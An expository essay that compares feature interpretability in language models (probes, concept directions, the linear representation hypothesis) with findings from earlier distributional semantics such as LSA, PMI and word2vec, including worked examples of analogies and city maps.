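# How Much of Feature Interpretability in Language Models Repeats Earlier Distributional Semantics

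## Background: word statistics and model features

Distributional semantics is the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. Since the late 1980s, researchers in the field have computed word vectors from the statistics of large bodies of text. Interpretability research, a younger field, studies the vectors that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Some of the two fields' findings are very similar. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered the rough layout of 50 US cities from word counts in newspapers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the internal activations of Meta's Llama-2 language models.

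Gurnee and Tegmark took their map as evidence that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". But newspaper word counts, which are clearly superficial statistics, also yield a map, though a much cruder one. How much of what interpretability researchers find in language models did word-vector researchers find first, and how much of it follows from word statistics alone?

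### The distributional hypothesis

Distributional semantics rests on the idea that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments and proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". In his example, as a collection of sentences grows, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same environments, apart from sentences that mention both (such as a remark that one is a fancy name for the other). *Lawyer* shares some of those environments but lacks many others, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined. The difference between two words' environments is therefore a rough measure of their difference in meaning.

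Harris claimed only a rough correlation between distribution and meaning, and he denied that the structure of a language matches some independent structure of meaning piece by piece. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair to him, thought that nobody could establish even distributional correlates of meaning differences.

The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth's *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930–1955* (1957). His example was *ass*, which often occurs with *you silly* and *don't be such an*. Firth treated this habitual company, or collocation, as one level of meaning among several, alongside grammar and the social situation of the speakers. He also noted that the English names of the months each have their own collocations, as in *March hare* and *April showers*. Firth was describing what a linguist could learn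 by collecting sentences, and he did not compute vectors.

### How to build a semantic space

A semantic space model applies the distributional hypothesis by giving each word a vector computed from its contexts, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. *From Frequency to Meaning*, a survey by Turney and Pantel (2010), describes the construction in four steps: count, weight, smooth and compare.

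Counting produces a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which may be a document, a paragraph, or the presence of another word a few places away. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) gives a small example with nine titles of technical memos, five on human–computer interaction and four on the mathematics of graphs, and twelve words that each occur in at least two titles. The row for *human* has a 1 under the first and fourth titles and zeros elsewhere. The row for *user* has a 1 under the second, third and fifth. The two words never occur in the same title, and the correlation between their rows is −0.38.

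Raw counts have an obvious flaw, which is that the most frequent words carry the least information. That *mouse* and *rat* both occur near *have* means little; that both occur near *exterminate* means a good deal. Weighting corrects for this. One common weight is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1989), adapted from information theory:

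PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

The numerator is the probability of seeing the two words together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. Suppose a passage contains *doctor* with probability 0.02, *nurse* with probability 0.01, and both with probability 0.002. If the words were independent, the probability of both would be 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is about 2.3. (Church and Hanks used base 2, which gives 3.3 for the same ratio. The base only changes the units.) A PMI of zero means the words co-occur exactly as often as they would by chance.

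Real associations can be far stronger than tenfold. In 15 million words of Associated Press text, Church and Hanks found *doctors* followed within a few words by *nurses* 30 times, for a base-2 score of 10.7. *Doctor* and *with* scored under 1. The measure is known to overrate rare words. If two words occur only together, the formula reduces to log(1/P(x)), which grows as the words get rarer, so a pair of misspellings that appears once can outscore *doctor* and *nurse*. Church and Hanks therefore ignored pairs seen five times or fewer. Many later models also set negative values to zero.

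The weighted table is still huge and mostly empty. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the usual third step, factors the table X into three matrices:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

U describes the words, V describes the contexts, and Σ holds the singular values, which rank the dimensions by how much of the variation in the table each accounts for. Keeping only the k largest singular values gives the closest approximation to X, in squared error, that uses only k dimensions. Each word now has a vector of k numbers instead of one number per context. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) applies this method to a table of word counts per document, usually with k around 300.

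When Landauer and colleagues compressed their table of titles to two dimensions, the correlation between *human* and *user* rose from −0.38 to 0.94. The words never co-occur, but they share neighbours: *interface*, *computer*, *system* and *EPS* (the name of a piece of software) each appear in one title with *human* and in another with *user*. With only two dimensions available, the decomposition has to represent the two words in nearly the same way. The correlation between *human* and *minors*, a term from graph theory, fell from −0.29 to −0.83. LSA's performance depends on the number of dimensions kept. On an 80-item synonym test, Landauer and colleagues report that it scored 52.7 percent after a correction for guessing with about 300 dimensions, but 13.5 percent with two or three and 15.8 percent with no compression.

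The last step compares vectors, normally by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths removes the effect of word frequency. If one synonym is ten times as common as another but has the same pattern of contexts, its vector is ten times as long and the cosine is still 1.

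LSA ignores word order within a passage. It also produces static word vectors, one fixed vector per word, so a word with several senses gets a kind of average position among them. Both properties matter for any comparison with language models. Landauer and colleagues observed in 1998 that the dimensions of their LSA space resembled the semantic features that psychologists had long postulated as the basis of word meaning. They added that matching dimensions to features would be very hard and that hardly anyone had tried.

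### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer begins with something close to a static word vector. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every token's vector. Part of what is added comes from other tokens in the text, through a mechanism called attention, and part comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's numbers to improve those predictions, but nobody specifies what the vectors in between should represent.

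An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a token in its context. *Bank* starts with the same vector in a sentence about loans as in one about rivers, but after a few layers the activations differ because the model has mixed in information from the surrounding words. LSA uses the same vector for *bank* in every context.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each place name through Llama-2 and saved the activation of its last token at every layer. Each activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions, depending on the model. The result for each layer was a table with a row per name and a column per dimension. A semantic space has the same form, and most of the tools for analysing one work on the other.

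### Features, directions and probes

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses *feature* to mean any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure in a model's vectors or to change by editing those vectors. Examples include the gender of a noun, the tone of a film review and the latitude of a city.

A concept direction is a direction in the vector space along which such a property increases. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activation for texts that lack the property from the average for texts that have it. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict the property from the vectors. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the activation and the weights w and constant b are fitted to labelled examples. The property is decodable if the probe predicts it well on examples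 not used in training. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their linear probes with ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a concept direction and a set of probe weights are different mathematical objects, although both are lists with one number per dimension. If a change of units doubles one coordinate of every activation, the concept direction also doubles in that coordinate, because it is a difference between activations. The probe's weight for that coordinate must halve to keep its readings the same. So the best direction for reading a property off an activation may not be the right direction to add to change that property, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

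Then there is the matter of room. A space of 8,192 dimensions holds at most 8,192 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of language plausibly needs more features than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. In the version that Yao and colleagues set out, an activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

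h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is a direction and each x is the strength of that feature in the current input.

For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the reading along each of the other two is −0.5, and ignoring negative readings recovers the right answer. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as few features are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the assumption that few features are active at a time to separate the overlapping ones. They are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

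### The linear representation hypothesis

All these tools are based on the claim that models represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues credit this wording to a 2022 study by Elhage and others. Lee and colleagues also counted the new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The phrase covers at least two claims, which Lee and colleagues take from a 2024 analysis by Smith. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that *all* the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form holds that *some* are. The strong form is easy to test and probably false as stated. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle. Yao and colleagues point out that a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so these examples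 are compatible with linearity if a linear feature can occupy a plane instead of a line.

The weak form has the opposite problem. A few good examples establish it, and no counterexample can refute it, because it claims only that "some" features fit. Success with one feature is also little evidence about another, even when both have the same name. For example, "gender" can mean the change from *king* to *queen* in one study and the bias in how a model continues a sentence about a nurse in another. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. It also has to state whether the feature can merely be decoded or whether the model's later computation depends on it. That seems right, and it applies equally to claims that a finding is old.

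### Where the earlier tradition ends

The natural dividing line between the two fields is 2013. The earlier tradition consists of the count-based models up to that year, including LSA. By Turney and Pantel's criterion, the numbers in such a model must derive from event frequencies, such as how often a word appears in a given context. This excludes a lot of older work with vectors, including that of psychologists who represented concepts as lists of numbers but got the numbers by questioning people.

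Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) resemble both LSA and transformers. Word2vec is a shallow network that learns its vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. GloVe is similarly shallow, but it fits its vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. Both learn through many small adjustments, as modern networks do, and both produce one fixed vector per word, as LSA does. Transformer activations, by contrast, change with the context.

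The line between word statistics and model features is blurred in one case. The best-known finding of the word-vector era is that the vector for *king* minus the vector for *queen* roughly equals *man* minus *woman*, and Lee and colleagues trace it to vectors from a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model. The starting date still matters, because a history that begins with word2vec leaves out the city map of 2009.

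### Four questions to ask of a finding

"This was already known" can mean several things. For any reported finding about a language model, it helps to ask:

1. Was the phenomenon known? Somebody may have reported the same pattern in word vectors, perhaps under another name and with weaker numbers.
2. Was the method known? Subtracting averages, fitting a linear regression and decomposing a table are all older than transformers.
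3. Do word statistics explain it? A mathematical derivation can show that co-occurrence counts alone would produce the pattern. So can a static baseline, which is the same probe run on static word vectors for the same items.
4. Does the model use it in computation? Researchers can test this by steering, that is, adding a direction to the activations and seeing how the output changes, or by removing the direction.

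A finding can repeat earlier work in one respect and be new in another. Researchers had recovered rough maps of cities from word statistics by 2009, but whether Llama-2 uses its map for anything is a separate question. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a successful probe does not imply that it does. If static word vectors match the model's probe score, word statistics are enough to produce the pattern, and the probe result alone is not evidence of anything more. The transformer may still have arrived at the pattern differently. If static vectors score lower, the cause may be a small corpus or a poor choice of weighting.

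The question of how a model uses its representations has almost no counterpart in earlier distributional semantics. LSA produces a table of vectors, and the researcher decides how to use them. In a transformer, every activation before the last layer feeds into further computation by the model itself.

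## The published record: what semantic space models found before word2vec

### Similarity

The best-known result from the count-based models comes from a vocabulary test. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, applied LSA to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. They counted the words in the opening of each of its 30,473 articles, about 150 words on average, and compressed the table of counts to 300 dimensions. The test consisted of 80 retired synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign applicants to US colleges. LSA's answer to each question was the option with the largest cosine with the problem word. For *levied*, the options were *imposed*, *believed*, *requested* and *correlated*. *Imposed*, the correct answer, had a cosine of 0.70, and the others were all below 0.1.

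LSA answered 64.4 percent of the TOEFL synonym questions correctly, while applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 percent. Landauer and Dumais had been told that this average was good enough for admission to many universities. LSA's cosines for the wrong options correlated 0.44 with how often the applicants chose them, so its mistakes somewhat resembled theirs. Because the applicants were mostly second-language speakers, the result is little guide to how LSA would compare with native readers.

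Landauer and Dumais use an example of three houses to explain why the number of dimensions matters so much. Someone estimates by eye that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. Those numbers fit a triangle. But if the houses stand along one straight road, the two shorter distances must add up to the longest, and better estimates are 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Someone who knows the right number of dimensions can use each estimate to correct the others. If the road bends, however, assuming a straight line makes the estimates worse.

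They also measured how much LSA learns about a word from passages that do not contain it. They replaced test words with nonsense words in a chosen number of passages, varied how much other text the model received, and fitted a formula to the results. They estimated that each paragraph a seventh grader reads adds about 0.05 words to the child's vocabulary through the words in it, and about 0.15 through better knowledge of words that are not in it. At 50 paragraphs a day, that is about ten new words a day, close to the rate at which schoolchildren learn them. The figure for children is an extrapolation, so it is less certain than the finding that LSA learns most of what it knows about a word from passages that do not contain it.

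Compression matters less when there is enough text. Turney (2001), in *Mining the Web for Synonyms*, answered the same 80 questions with plain PMI and no compression. He used the search engine AltaVista to count web pages where the problem word appeared within ten words of each option, and left out pages with *not* close by, because antonyms also tend to appear together. He got 73.75 percent right, compared with 36.8 percent for the uncompressed encyclopedia table and 25 percent for guessing. AltaVista indexed about 350 million pages, and Turney suspected that this volume explained the difference, though he also used a much shorter window than Landauer and Dumais. Either way, a poor score from a small corpus is weak evidence that word statistics lack the information needed to answer the questions.

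Lund and Burgess (1996), in *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence*, got similar results with a different method. Their model, HAL (Hyperspace Analogue to Language), used text from Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Landauer and Dumais describe a version built from 160 million words. It slides a ten-word window along the text and counts which words occur together, giving nearer pairs more weight. This produces a table with 70,000 rows and columns. Instead of applying SVD, the HAL researchers kept the 200 columns whose values varied most. Similarities between the vectors reproduced results from priming experiments, in which people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

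Landauer and Dumais also computed the dissimilarity (one minus the cosine) of every pair of digits from 1 to 9. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space of a few dimensions so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities. Along the first dimension, the digits fell in numerical order, and their positions correlated 0.98 with the logarithms of their values. In a 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer, people judging which of two digits was larger had behaved as if they used a logarithmic scale.

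The dimension may reflect how common a digit is rather than its size, because small digits are more common in English than large ones, and their frequency also tracks the logarithm of their value. Landauer and Dumais acknowledged this but thought it made little difference to their argument that a single dimension of the space could match a human judgment. They also guessed that there may often be "projections of word meanings onto locally defined dimensions", an idea close to that of a concept direction, but left it for future work.

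### Maps

Louwerse and Zwaan proposed that "cities that are located together are debated together". They built a separate LSA space from each of three newspapers, using three to five million words per newspaper from 1994 to 1996. In each space, they computed the cosine between every pair of 50 cities, used multidimensional scaling to place the cities in two dimensions, and compared the layout with a real map. As a check, they repeated the comparison with a trillion words of web text, this time counting how often city names appeared within a few words of each other. They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a blank sheet of paper.

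| Source of the map | Longitude | Latitude | Two-dimensional fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Web co-occurrence counts | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Students, averaged | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

All the figures are correlations with the true positions. The last column comes from a regression that fits one whole map to another. The students' figure in that column is oddly low given their results on each coordinate, so the separate coordinates are probably the safer comparison. On those, the newspapers' correlations are clearly lower than people's. The best newspaper correlation, 0.61, accounts for 37 percent of the variation in longitude, and the worst accounts for 8 percent.

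Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have similar vectors merely because *Tennessee* follows both. The web check addressed this possibility by using counts of only the city names. These counts gave about the same accuracy, although they needed a corpus some 250,000 times larger. How often a newspaper mentioned a city correlated between 0.61 and 0.85 with its population, compared with 0.51 for the students' guesses.

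These correlations are not comparable with the scores of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2, because those probes were trained on true coordinates, while Louwerse and Zwaan used the real map only to judge their result. They also looked for a latitude or longitude dimension among LSA's 300, but the best candidates correlated only 0.27 to 0.49 with the real coordinates and were different dimensions in each newspaper. They did not try the weighted combination of dimensions that a linear probe uses. With 300 dimensions and only 50 cities, ordinary regression can fit any coordinates perfectly, so a fair attempt would have needed a penalty on large weights and some held-out cities.

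Multidimensional scaling has another limit, which Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged. It recovers relative positions and cannot tell a map from the same map with north and south swapped. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, raised the same objection to the earlier studies and took the missing axes from the words for the compass points:

text latitude of a city = cos(city, *North*) − cos(city, *South*)

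If all the vectors have length 1, this is the same as taking the dot product of the city's vector with the difference *North* − *South*, a concept direction made from two words. Gatti and colleagues applied it to 25 European capitals in eight languages, using static vectors from fastText, a descendant of word2vec. Real latitude accounted for 24 percent of the variation in text latitude, and real longitude for 10 percent of the variation in text longitude. The longitude result may be weaker partly because *East* and *West* are also political words in Europe. So the axes are present in static vectors, but they are noisy.

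The noise seems to have something in common with human error. When Gatti and colleagues asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities lay farther north, real latitude better predicted whether they answered correctly, but text latitude better predicted how fast they answered. The same was true in a second experiment, in which students matched city names to a dot on a map.

The settings explain much of the low accuracy in 2009. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, call the original correlations "low-to-moderate". They rebuilt the spaces from the same three newspapers and found that leaving out short documents raised the average two-dimensional correlation to 0.66, compared with an average of 0.41 for the three original values. On average, 200 dimensions also worked better than the usual 300.

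Their last method is closer to a probe. They supplied the true locations of 1,283 other US places, found the places with the highest PMI with each of the 50 cities in web text, and averaged those places' coordinates after dropping outliers. The correlation with the real map rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many neighbours they used. Simple co-occurrence counts can therefore place a city quite accurately once a researcher provides some known locations. The result does not show that the method beats LSA, because it used much more text as well as the extra coordinates.

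### Scales from bad to good

Cosine similarity is poor at telling opposites apart. *Hot* and *cold* both describe weather, water and meals, so they appear in similar contexts. Landauer, Laham and Foltz, in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition*, found an average LSA cosine of 0.18 between antonyms and 0.17 between synonyms, against 0.01 for unrelated words. But they could easily extract a dominant dimension along which the two sides of an antonym pair differed, using thesaurus words related to each member.

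Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, turned this kind of contrast into a general method. They wanted to score any word from negative to positive, a scale that matches the main dimension psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues had found in people's word ratings in the 1950s. They chose seven positive seed words (*good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior*) and seven negative ones (*bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior*). A word's score is its total association with the first set minus its total association with the second:

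score(w) = Σ A(w, positive seed) − Σ A(w, negative seed)

A can be any measure of association. Turney and Littman used PMI from AltaVista counts in one version and LSA cosines in another. They tested the method on 3,596 words that an existing dictionary labelled positive or negative. With the web counts, the sign of the score matched the label for 82.8 percent of the words, compared with 55 percent for always answering "negative". When the method skipped words with scores near zero, accuracy rose above 95 percent. On a sample of 28 words, 25 volunteers matched the dictionary labels 94 percent of the time on average.

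The LSA version is mathematically a concept direction. With all vectors scaled to length 1, each cosine is a dot product, and the sum rearranges to

score(w) = w · (Σ positive seeds − Σ negative seeds)

The expression in brackets is seven times the difference between the average positive seed and the average negative seed. Interpretability researchers subtract averages of activations in the same way. The PMI version is also a linear readout, but on the uncompressed table. It adds the entries in seven columns and subtracts the entries in seven others. So by 2003, researchers had both a good–bad direction in word statistics and the usual method for finding one. But that direction captured a property of words, while a language model's activations can also carry the tone of a whole sentence.

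### Analogies

The arithmetic behind the *king* and *queen* analogy of 2013 is forty years older. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that people solve "A is to B as C is to what?" by finding the point that lies in the same direction and at the same distance from C as B does from A:

I = C + B − A

The points A, B, I and C form a parallelogram. The model predicts that people will tend to choose the available answer nearest to I.

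For example, three digits can represent a family term by sex, generation, and whether the relative is in the direct line. If *son* is (0, 0, 0), then *daughter* is (1, 0, 0) and *uncle* is (0, 1, 1). For "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?", the formula gives (0, 1, 1) + (1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1), which is *aunt*.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson assigned those codes by hand. For a real test they used a space derived from human judgments. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate the dissimilarity of every pair among 30 common mammals, and multidimensional scaling had fitted the ratings reasonably well in three dimensions. From this set Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew animals at random to make 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four possible answers at increasing distances from I. They gave the problems to 35 students. The nearest answer got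 70.9 percent of first choices, the next nearest 17.7 percent, and the farthest about 4 percent. (For the rat and the pig, the students' favourite was *cow*.)

They also fitted a rule in which an answer's appeal is proportional to exp(−2.9d), where d is its distance from I. Under this rule, an answer half a unit closer should be about 4.3 times as popular, which is close to the observed ratio of 4.0 between the nearest and second-nearest answers. Across all the options, the predicted and observed numbers of choices had a correlation of 0.93.

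A second experiment tested the geometry more directly. If choices depend only on I, the point that completes the parallelogram, then two problems with no animals in common should lead to the same choices whenever they share that point. "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" are one such pair. Rumelhart and Abrahamson report that both experiments supported the model. The model covers only 30 mammals, and its space came from people's judgments, not from text.

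Turney also worked on analogies, using text but not the parallelogram. His latent relational analysis, described in *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis*, gives each *pair* of words a vector that represents the relation between them. The cosine between two such vectors measures how similar the relations are. Each vector is based on the phrases that join the two words in a large corpus. If *carpenter* and *wood* tend to appear in the same joining phrases as *mason* and *stone*, the two pairs get similar vectors, even if *carpenter* and *stone* rarely appear together.

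Turney (2006), in *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, reports results on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the US college entrance exam. Each question gives one pair of words and asks which of five other pairs has the most similar relation, so guessing gets 20 percent. Latent relational analysis scored 56 percent, an earlier vector method 47 percent, and a method based on WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, 43 percent. The average for college applicants was 57 percent. By these numbers, the title of an earlier Turney report, *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*, is fair, at least for the average applicant.

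The new result in 2013 was that vector arithmetic worked on word vectors learned from text alone. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had already used this arithmetic, but on a space made from human ratings. Turney had solved analogies from text, but he used a separate vector for each pair of words, so he never subtracted one word's vector from another's.

### Small tests, bags of words and no network

Most of these studies used very few items. The table below gives rough 95 percent confidence ranges, calculated only from the number of items and the score.

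| Result | Items | Score | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer and Dumais, synonyms | 80 questions | 64.4% | 54–75% |
| Turney, synonyms from web counts | 80 questions | 73.75% | 64–83% |
| Turney, analogies | 374 questions | 56% | 51–61% |
| Turney and Littman, positive and negative words | 3,596 words | 82.8% | 82–84% |
| Louwerse and Zwaan, *Wall Street Journal* map | 50 cities | 0.53 | 0.29–0.70 |
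| Louwerse and Zwaan, *New York Times* map | 50 cities | 0.28 | 0.00–0.52 |

LSA's near-exact tie with the TOEFL applicants was partly luck, since a different set of 80 questions could easily have moved its score by several points. The *New York Times* map on its own is barely distinguishable from chance, but the same pattern appeared in two other newspapers and in web text, so chance is an unlikely explanation overall. The digit result is based on nine data points. Researchers also chose some settings, such as the number of dimensions, by seeing what worked, usually on the same items they used for their reported results.

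None of the models had an adequate account of sentences. LSA represents a passage as the average of its word vectors, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. This works better than one might expect. Landauer, Laham and Foltz graded student essays by comparing each essay's average vector with those of essays that experts had already marked, and by measuring the vector's length. The resulting grades correlated between 0.64 and 0.84 with the average of two human graders, who correlated between 0.65 and 0.83 with each other. (Those are the figures for three sets of essays. For a fourth, the published paper still has the placeholder ".XX".)

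Averaging word vectors can capture some context. Landauer and Dumais took a sentence about a baseball player catching a high fly and averaged the vectors of its words. The average had a cosine of 0.37 with *ball* and 0.17 with *insect*, while the fixed vector for *fly* had a cosine of 0.02 with *ball* and 0.69 with *insect*. They suggested several ways to derive a word's meaning in context from its single vector but did not settle on one.

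Averaging also permanently loses other information. Turney and Littman scored a bank review that warned customers to expect a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in their pockets. The sentence came out positive because *warm* is such a positive word. Landauer and colleagues acknowledged the general problem. Their method measured only similarity, so it could not represent causal or logical relations, and it could not produce sentences.

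Finally, this work lacks evidence that the models had learned to use directions such as good–bad. Landauer and Dumais pointed out that LSA can be written as a three-layer neural network, with words at one end, passages at the other and about 300 units in between. But every step in that network is linear. A researcher could add the good–bad direction to the vector for *weather* and recompute which passages the word fits best, but the answer would follow directly from the matrix multiplication and would not show that the model had learned to use the direction for anything.

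## Mathematical evidence: why word counts produce directions and analogies

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a point close to *queen*, first with vectors from a recurrent network and then with word2vec. Their main test set has 19,544 questions, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats", grouped into 13 families. The result was surprising because word2vec trains only on pairs of nearby words, not on analogies. Over the next twelve years, researchers explained much of the result, mostly through co-occurrence counts, which record how often words appear near each other.

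### What word2vec computes

The usual version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns to distinguish pairs of words that occur near each other in the text from random pairs. For each real pair, the program draws k random ones, and the network estimates how likely each pair is to be real. Each word has two vectors, one as the target word (w) and one as part of the context (c). The estimate depends only on their dot product, w · c, which represents the log odds that the pair is real.

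The best possible estimate is easy to work out. For each real pair that the program takes from the text, the particular pair (x, y) turns up P(x, y) times on average as a real pair and k × P(x) × P(y) times as a random one. The odds that it is real are the ratio of the two, so the ideal dot product is

w · c = log [ P(x, y) / (k × P(x) × P(y)) ] = PMI(x, y) − log k

If *doctor* and *nurse* occur together ten times as often as chance predicts and k is 5, the odds are 2 to 1 and the dot product should be log 2, or about 0.69.

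Levy and Goldberg (2014) proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that word2vec's training leads towards two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce the PMI table with a constant subtracted, although word2vec never builds a co-occurrence table. LSA does something very similar when it uses SVD to factor its table of counts.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every entry in the table. A few hundred dimensions can only approximate the table, and the results depend on the method of approximation. When Levy and Goldberg used SVD for the factorisation, the resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on word similarity but worse on analogies. They suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives frequent pairs more weight in the fit.

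A later result gives the vectors themselves. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's training objective with an approximation that performs almost the same in practice and has an exact solution. That solution depends only on the corpus statistics and the training settings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, write the relevant table as

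M\*(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i)P(j) ] / ½[ P(i, j) + P(i)P(j) ]

The numerator is how often two words co-occur minus how often they would by chance, and the denominator is the average of those two frequencies. For weak associations, M\* is nearly the same as PMI. A pair that co-occurs 1.5 times as often as chance has an M\* of 0.40 and a PMI of 0.41. For *doctor* and *nurse*, the values are 1.64 and 2.30. M\* is always between −2 and 2, which is convenient because most pairs of words never co-occur. These pairs have an M\* of −2 and a PMI of minus infinity.

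M\* is symmetric, so it splits into eigenvectors, which play the same part here as SVD's dimensions do in LSA. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table that list accounts for. The word vectors are then

coordinate μ of word i = Φ(i, μ) × √|λ(μ)|

where Φ(i, μ) is word i's entry in the eigenvector with the μth-largest eigenvalue, λ(μ). A 300-dimensional embedding keeps the top 300 eigenvectors, and training adds them to the vectors one group at a time. If there is a gender direction in these vectors, it must come from the top eigenvectors of a table that anyone could have computed without a network.

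### Why multiplication produces parallelograms

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, show why those eigenvectors would contain analogies. In their model each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, female or not, and plural or not. (The three-digit codes that Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave to family terms in 1973 were lists of the same kind.) Each attribute multiplies the rate at which two words co-occur by some factor, and the factor depends only on whether each of the two words has that attribute:

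P(i, j) / [P(i) × P(j)] = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = log F₁ + log F₂ + log F₃ + …

Changing a word's gender changes one term of this sum. The size of the change depends on the context word j, but it is the same for *man* as for *king*, because being royal affects a different term. In each column of the table, the step from *man* to *woman* therefore makes the same change as the step from *king* to *queen*, so the four words form a parallelogram.

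This made-up example has only two context words, *throne* and *she*. The middle columns show how often each word co-occurs with them relative to chance, and the last column shows the logarithms.

| Word | With *throne* | With *she* | PMI vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 20.1 | 0.37 | (3, −1) |
| *man* | 1 | 0.37 | (0, −1) |
| *woman* | 1 | 2.7 | (0, 1) |
| *queen* | 20.1 | 2.7 | (3, 1) |

Going from *man* to *woman* multiplies the rate for *she* by about 7.4 and leaves the rate for *throne* unchanged. If going from *king* to *queen* has the same effect, the first three rows determine the fourth, and *queen* must be at (3, −1) − (0, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 1).

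In this example each context word responds to only one attribute, so the arithmetic would also work without the logarithm. But suppose *tiara* is ten times as common around royal words and three times as common around female ones. The rates are then 1 for *man*, 3 for *woman*, 10 for *king* and 30 for *queen*. With raw rates, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 10 − 1 + 3 = 12, which is far from 30. With natural logarithms, it gives 2.3 − 0 + 1.1 = 3.4, which is log 30.

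In this model, compressing the PMI table to nine coordinates per word keeps every parallelogram exact. Eight attributes define 256 possible words, but the table has at most nine independent dimensions, one per attribute plus a constant.

Korchinski and colleagues wanted to explain four earlier observations about word vectors. The top eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table already separate aspects of meaning. Analogies improve as the embedding keeps more eigenvectors, then level off. They work better with PMI than with the raw ratios. They also still work when researchers remove from the corpus the word pairs that the analogy is about. Korchinski and colleagues credit this last result to a 2020 study by Chiang and others.

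The model explains the first two because its top eigenvectors after the constant one are the attributes themselves, so each added dimension captures another attribute until all are included. The third follows from the *tiara* problem. A table of raw ratios also has eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, such as "royal and female", and these distort the parallelogram when the embedding has enough dimensions to include them.

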